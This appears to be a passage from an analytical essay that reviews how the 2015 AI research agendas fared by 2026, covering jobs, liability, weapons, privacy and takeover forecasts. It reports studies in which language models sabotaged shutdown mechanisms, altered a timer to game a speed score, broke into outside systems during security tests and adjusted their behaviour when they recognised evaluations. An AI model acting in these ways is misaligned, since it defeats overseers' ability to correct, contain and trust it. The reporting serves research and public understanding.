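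If the gap did widen, the document's unusual structure would help separate its influence from that of other events at the time. It listed verification, validity, security and control under both the short-term and long-term headings, but economics and law only under the short-term one. If the headings pushed researchers apart, near-term and long-term work should have separated more in economics and law than in the four technical areas. In this invented example, a value of 1 means there are as many links between near-term and long-term researchers as chance would produce.

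| Subject | 2010–2014 | 2016–2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four technical areas | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Economics and law | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The headings might explain the extra fall of 0.3, but other events could too. The ProPublica article on criminal risk scores, for example, probably affected legal scholars more than people who verify software. Research on discrimination was on neither list, so it provides another check. If it moved away from long-term research as fast as economics and law did, the headings are an unlikely cause. It would also help to know whether the change was greatest among people who had cited the document or applied for the 2015 grants. With the applicants' permission, historians could search the applications for people who had changed their plans to fit one of the headings.

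An experiment could test the mechanism with fewer resources. Researchers would give one group of students the 2015 topics under the two original headings, and another group the same topics in a single list, like the one Horvitz wrote in 2014. Both groups would then divide a research budget among the topics and say which specialists they would want to work with. If the first group separated near-term and long-term topics more in its choices, that would show that headings like these can divide people, but not that they did so in 2015. The students should be new to the subject, because anyone who has followed it already knows about the two camps.

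## 2025–2026: what became of the two lists

The 2015 headings, "short-term" and "long-term", were partly a guess about which problems would arise soon and which would arise only with much more capable machines. Nearly twelve years later, developers are finding early versions of several long-term problems in commercial products, and governments are still arguing over much of the short-term list. Four items from each list show how the guess turned out.

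### Shutdown and rewards

In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called for research on systems that accept shutdown and do not tamper with their own rewards.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether existing chatbots would resist being shut down. They gave several leading models simple problems to solve and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, up to 97% of the time, and some did so despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the models. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they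 told the models they tested that shutdown took priority over unfinished work, and the models complied.

This makes it unlikely that those models valued their own survival. But the 2015 argument was that even a system without a survival instinct would treat shutdown as an obstacle if it was bent on finishing its task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda think this is roughly what happened. Nobody yet has a design that guarantees the right behaviour in a more capable system. The 2015 idea of writing a suitable utility function does not apply to language models, because they have no explicit utility function for an engineer to edit, so developers rely on training and then test the result.

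METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found reward tampering in ordinary programming work (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). In one case, OpenAI's o3 model had to make a program run faster and altered the timer that measured the program's speed. o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts on one set of research-engineering tasks and in under 1% on another. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user would want such behaviour, and all ten answers were no.

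In 2015 such tampering was considered a long-term danger. By 2025 a commercial model was interfering with the measurement, although it was far from surpassing people at most cognitive tasks. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and had won one of the 2015 grants, expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, according to Patel's summary of their interview in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

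### Models that got out of their tests

The long-term list also included "containers" for systems that might misbehave, and secure places to test them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four times its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a model it was testing had acted against a real software project.

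Russell and his co-authors treated containment mainly as a design problem, but laboratories have found that it is also a problem in everyday operation, because even a well-designed container won't work if someone sets it up badly.

Another difficulty is that models can now often tell when they are being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. It may also mistake the real world for a test and do harm while believing that nothing is at stake. More realistic tests help with the first problem but may make the second more likely.

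### Proof by the thousand pages

Verification has come further than any other item on the long-term list, though mostly in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how the company's agents took 24 days to produce a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

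The 2015 paper's model of verified software was seL4, an operating-system kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, which took about 20 person-years to prove correct. If AI can do such work in days, engineers could verify much more of the software that cars, hospitals and AI systems run on. That would fulfil a large part of the short-term agenda and the part of the long-term agenda that builds directly on it.

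A computer can check whether a proof establishes a theorem about groups because the theorem has an exact statement. The same method would not show that an AI system is safe. Russell and his co-authors pointed out that nobody has an equally formal statement of what "beneficial" means, so no proof can establish that a specification captures it. They also wanted a theory linking formal specifications to physical events, and there is still no such theory for a large neural network acting on the open internet.

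Self-modifying systems were the most distinctive long-term problem in verification. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a partial way around the obstacle from Gödel's theorems. Their method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that lets a reasoner come to trust its own future beliefs, but it is much too slow to use. Meanwhile, companies have begun to use AI to help build the next generation of AI without first proving that it will be safe. Instead, people test the new model and decide whether the results are good enough.

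### Do the defenders win?

On security, the 2015 authors ventured a forecast, that cryptography would favour defenders.

They had a good reason to think so. Each bit added to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but adds almost no work for the defender. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second would take about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. But this assumes that the attacker has to guess. If someone found a mathematical shortcut that reduced the work to that of guessing a 64-bit key, the same machine would finish in about seven months.

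In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had discovered that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are weaker than people had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics of the methods, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the public faces no immediate threat.

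The forecast has not clearly failed. The people who found the weaknesses wanted to fix them and told the American government first. The post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft had backed the government's call to adopt those standards sooner. If everyone adopts them, defenders may end up with the advantage.

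Upgrading takes a long time, which is a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several years moving their own systems to the new standards and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A hospital or a small bank may take much longer, while an attacker needs to find a weakness only once. If any of the weak algorithms encrypt messages, attackers may have stored old traffic that they could read later, and no upgrade would protect it. The two companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. The 2015 forecast compared attack and defence in principle and did not consider how slowly institutions replace their software.

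### Jobs

The short-term list opened by asking which jobs machines would take over and in what order. The question drew on Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which put 47% of American employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Ten years later, American unemployment was below 4%. Many readers had expected worse, but the paper had estimated which jobs machines might be able to do, not how many people would lose them.

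So far, language models have affected young workers' employment more than average pay or hours. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on average pay or hours. Both findings could be right, since an employer can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. But the data predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks on their own.

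The urgency of the jobs problem, supposedly a short-term one, now depends heavily on forecasts about very capable machines, which belong to the long-term list. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If such AI arrives that soon, the 2015 questions about taxes, basic income and how people flourish without work will need answers within a couple of years. If it is decades away, the usual remedies of retraining and a safety net may be enough.

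### Cars, weapons and cameras

Lawmakers have made more progress on vehicle liability than on any other item, though they have answered the 2015 question of whether AI needs its own law differently. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a car drives itself, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is in control. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in 2027. The European Union extended existing law instead. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

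The United States has left much of the question to juries. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was using Autopilot and had taken his eyes off the road. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million. There is still no simple rule for dividing responsibility when a system drives most of the time but relies on a person to take over. The 2015 document had listed that handover as a technical problem of control.

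The hoped-for safety benefit of driverless cars looks real. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless trips with human driving and estimated 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. That was too little driving to measure the effect on deaths, because the US has only about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

Autonomous weapons have spread faster than agreement about them, and the 2015 question of how to define autonomy for a ban is still open. In December 2024, 166 countries voted at the United Nations for further talks, with three against. The Secretary-General wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. In Ukraine, jamming gave both armies a reason to let drones finish an attack without a radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled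 Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

These drones show why a definition is hard to write. If a soldier picks out a tank on a screen and the drone flies the last kilometre alone, a person has chosen the target. But if the tank drives behind a barn and the drone picks up a different vehicle on the other side, it is much less clear who chose the target. A treaty could require a human to choose each target and still not specify how long that choice stays valid.

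Europe has partly answered the 2015 question of what privacy means once AI can interpret surveillance data. Its law now bans the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and limits live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. Those rules deal with the collection of images, but models can also infer personal details from what people write online. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues showed that the best model could guess details such as Reddit users' location, income and sex from their comments with up to 85% accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do it.

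A ban on scraping does not stop a jealous acquaintance from pasting someone's posts into a chatbot. Regulators can inspect a company's database, but they can hardly check every private conversation for unwelcome guesses, and trying would create another privacy problem.

### A long term of three years

The most striking change since 2015 is in when people expect very capable machines. METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure had been about an hour.

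Forecasters have moved their dates accordingly. This table compares the surveys that Bostrom cited with recent forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The April entry comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Surveys that Bostrom pooled | Human-level machine intelligence | 50% chance by 2040 |
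| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | A company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | The same | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

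The main reason for the November change was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Under the AI Futures Project's own model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening so soon.

Outsiders can't easily check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecast that moves by more than a year because of one such report could move back.

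Even so, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had expected too much, and not by much. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a smaller example. In January she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but the new tasks are harder, so the two are not strictly comparable.

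Christiano opened a series of three lectures in Toronto that November with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

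His estimates for the coming year are lower and depend on what he was asked to predict. He told Patel there was a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he gave a much lower figure for an actual takeover. The two estimates are compatible because a system could have the ability to take over without using it.

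None of these numbers is based on a measured frequency, and people who reject the reasoning behind them will not accept the dates either. But they show what the people most worried about loss of control now mean by it. Three years is about as long as the European Union took to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. Someone who agrees with Christiano has no reason to think the danger concerns only future generations, and may consider a plan to reform labour markets by 2035 more speculative than work on preventing loss of control.

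### Catastrophe by accumulation

Dates are a poor way to tell the camps apart if loss of control may be only a few years away and a biased institution may last for a century. Several writers have proposed distinctions based on how harm would come about. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later worked with Gyevnár to measure the distance between the two fields, proposed one in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025).

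A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, usually caused by a superintelligence that escapes control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms. Kasirzadeh's scenario starts from problems that AI ethics researchers already study, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, convincing fakes reduce trust in news and elections, which makes it harder for governments to respond to lost jobs or cyberattacks. Eventually society is so weakened that a shock it would once have survived, such as a wave of attacks on power grids, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

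This account gives the two camps a shared causal chain, because preventing today's harms becomes a way of preventing catastrophe. The most serious objection to it is that societies also repair themselves. A simple invented model makes the disagreement clearer. Let h be the new damage each year and r the share of existing damage that people repair:

damage next year = (1 − r) × damage this year + h

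Damage then settles at h ÷ r. With 5 units of new damage a year (h) and a repair rate of 10% (r), it levels off at 50. If collapse begins at 60, harms can continue at this rate forever without causing a collapse. But if the harms also weaken the courts, newspapers and regulators that do the repairing, and r falls to 8%, damage rises toward 62.5 and the society collapses, even though new damage stayed at 5 units a year.

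Kasirzadeh's argument therefore needs evidence that AI's harms damage the capacity for repair, not just that they are numerous. Nobody knows where a real threshold lies. A critic can fairly say that almost any social problem might count as existential if it only has to contribute to an eventual collapse. A decisive catastrophe is also hard to forecast, but it is easy to define.

### Gradual disempowerment

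*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a scenario in which people could lose their influence over the economy while it kept growing.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) starts with the question of why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that they depend on people: companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to produce and pass on its ideas. This gives ordinary people leverage even where their formal rights are weak. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in each role, competition will push companies and states to use it, including those that would prefer not to. Institutions will then have less reason to look after people. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in another. For instance,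 companies that no longer employ many voters could spend their profits on changing the law. In the end people might be unable to influence their own future, or even to secure what they need to live.

This could happen without any machine rebelling or deceiving anyone. A system could do exactly what its owner asks, and the owner could be responding sensibly to competitors. Solving the 2015 document's problem of control would therefore not be enough. That document cited Qatar's citizens as people who do not need to work, but Kulveit and his co-authors point out that governments that live on natural resources, and so do not depend on their citizens' taxes, often give them less say. Total output could rise throughout, which fits the 2015 warning that GDP might mislead in an automated economy.

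The hardest objection for Kulveit and his colleagues to meet is probably that people with obedient and very capable machines would not let this happen. Pensioners do no work but keep considerable influence through their votes and savings. An AI that served its user could warn her that she was losing influence and help her to organise with others. Their best answer is that each person, company and country may see the danger and still be unable to stop alone, as happens in arms races. How persuasive that is depends on who owns the machines, since widely shared ownership would leave most people with something to bargain with.

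### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who had criticized the 2023 pause letter, argued that neither a sudden nor a gradual AI takeover should be the default expectation. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet. They thought AI was important, but called it "normal" because they saw it as a technology that people adopt and control through familiar institutions, not as something like a new species.

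Narayanan and Kapoor separated the invention of a method from the building of useful products, and both from adoption. They argued that each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In medicine and other areas where mistakes can kill, regulation and caution slow adoption further. They therefore expected society to have time to notice problems and respond, and many people's work to shift towards supervising AI. They wanted governments to prepare for accidents and misuse by making society more resilient, instead of trying to keep powerful models in a few hands.

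Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when AI was much more capable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They chart views about AI on two axes: how seriously a person takes AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable system and its effects on society.

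Kapoor and colleagues think that many company leaders take only AI's potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others focus on the obstacles and want to preserve existing institutions. In medicine, for example, one side expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

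The chart improves on a timeline because it sorts people by what they think causes change. It fits AI ethics less well, because a researcher who wants to abolish a biased benefits system may doubt that AI is very capable without defending the status quo.

The most important objection concerns AI research. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can use a new model, but an AI company can use its own model the day it is ready. If AI speeds up the building of better AI, capabilities could advance rapidly inside a few companies while the rest of society is still adapting to the last generation. METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic is evidence that this has started. Slow adoption also does not protect a company from a model that breaks into its computers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens), a blogger suggests that the original essay is popular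 because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

Kapoor and his co-authors take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and are trying to measure it. They see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and those whose results a computer can check, where progress has been rapid. When they had AI agents do research and write papers about it, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. METR's November results partly support their view. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. The dispute is therefore about whether skill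 at checkable work will carry over to choosing what to research, and how soon.

### What divides people apart from timing

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong tried to locate such disagreements systematically. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement.

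| Root of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Severity is partly a question about causes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as they go, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. People also disagree about which outcome would be worst. Christiano considers a takeover terrible even if everybody survives, because it would end human self-government. Someone who already has little say in how she is governed might not see that as an entirely new loss.

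The two research communities differ more over evidence than the podcast guests do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe AI ethics as a field that has long worked on injustice and tangible harms, and AI safety as one that mainly tries to anticipate dangers. Ethics researchers can count wrongful arrests, while safety researchers worried about takeover have to argue from laboratory tests and theory, because evidence from an actual takeover would come too late. Incidents such as those of 2026 narrow this difference because they are documented events, but a person can accept every detail of an incident and still doubt that it leads to catastrophe.

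**Values** seem to matter little in the table, but the study may understate their importance. It compared optimists with pessimists on one technology podcast, not AI ethics with AI safety, and guests left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. The employment debate shows how people can agree about facts and still disagree about values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about who will gain and about what society owes the people who lose from a change that benefits people on average. A better labour-market forecast would not settle the second disagreement.

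Remedies differ even among people who are equally alarmed. Lifland and his co-authors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience and institutional reform. Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, objects to the products themselves. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), she and Muldowney call the search for responsible uses an "untenable middle ground".

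Suppose a hospital could start using a chatbot tomorrow to decide which patients a doctor should see first. Bender and Muldowney would presumably ask why the hospital was not hiring more staff. Kapoor and his co-authors would ask how the hospital's procedures and the rules on medical software should change. Kulveit might worry about patients' influence once hospitals everywhere depend more on such systems than on nurses. Lifland could be content with this chatbot, as long as nobody was training a far more powerful one.
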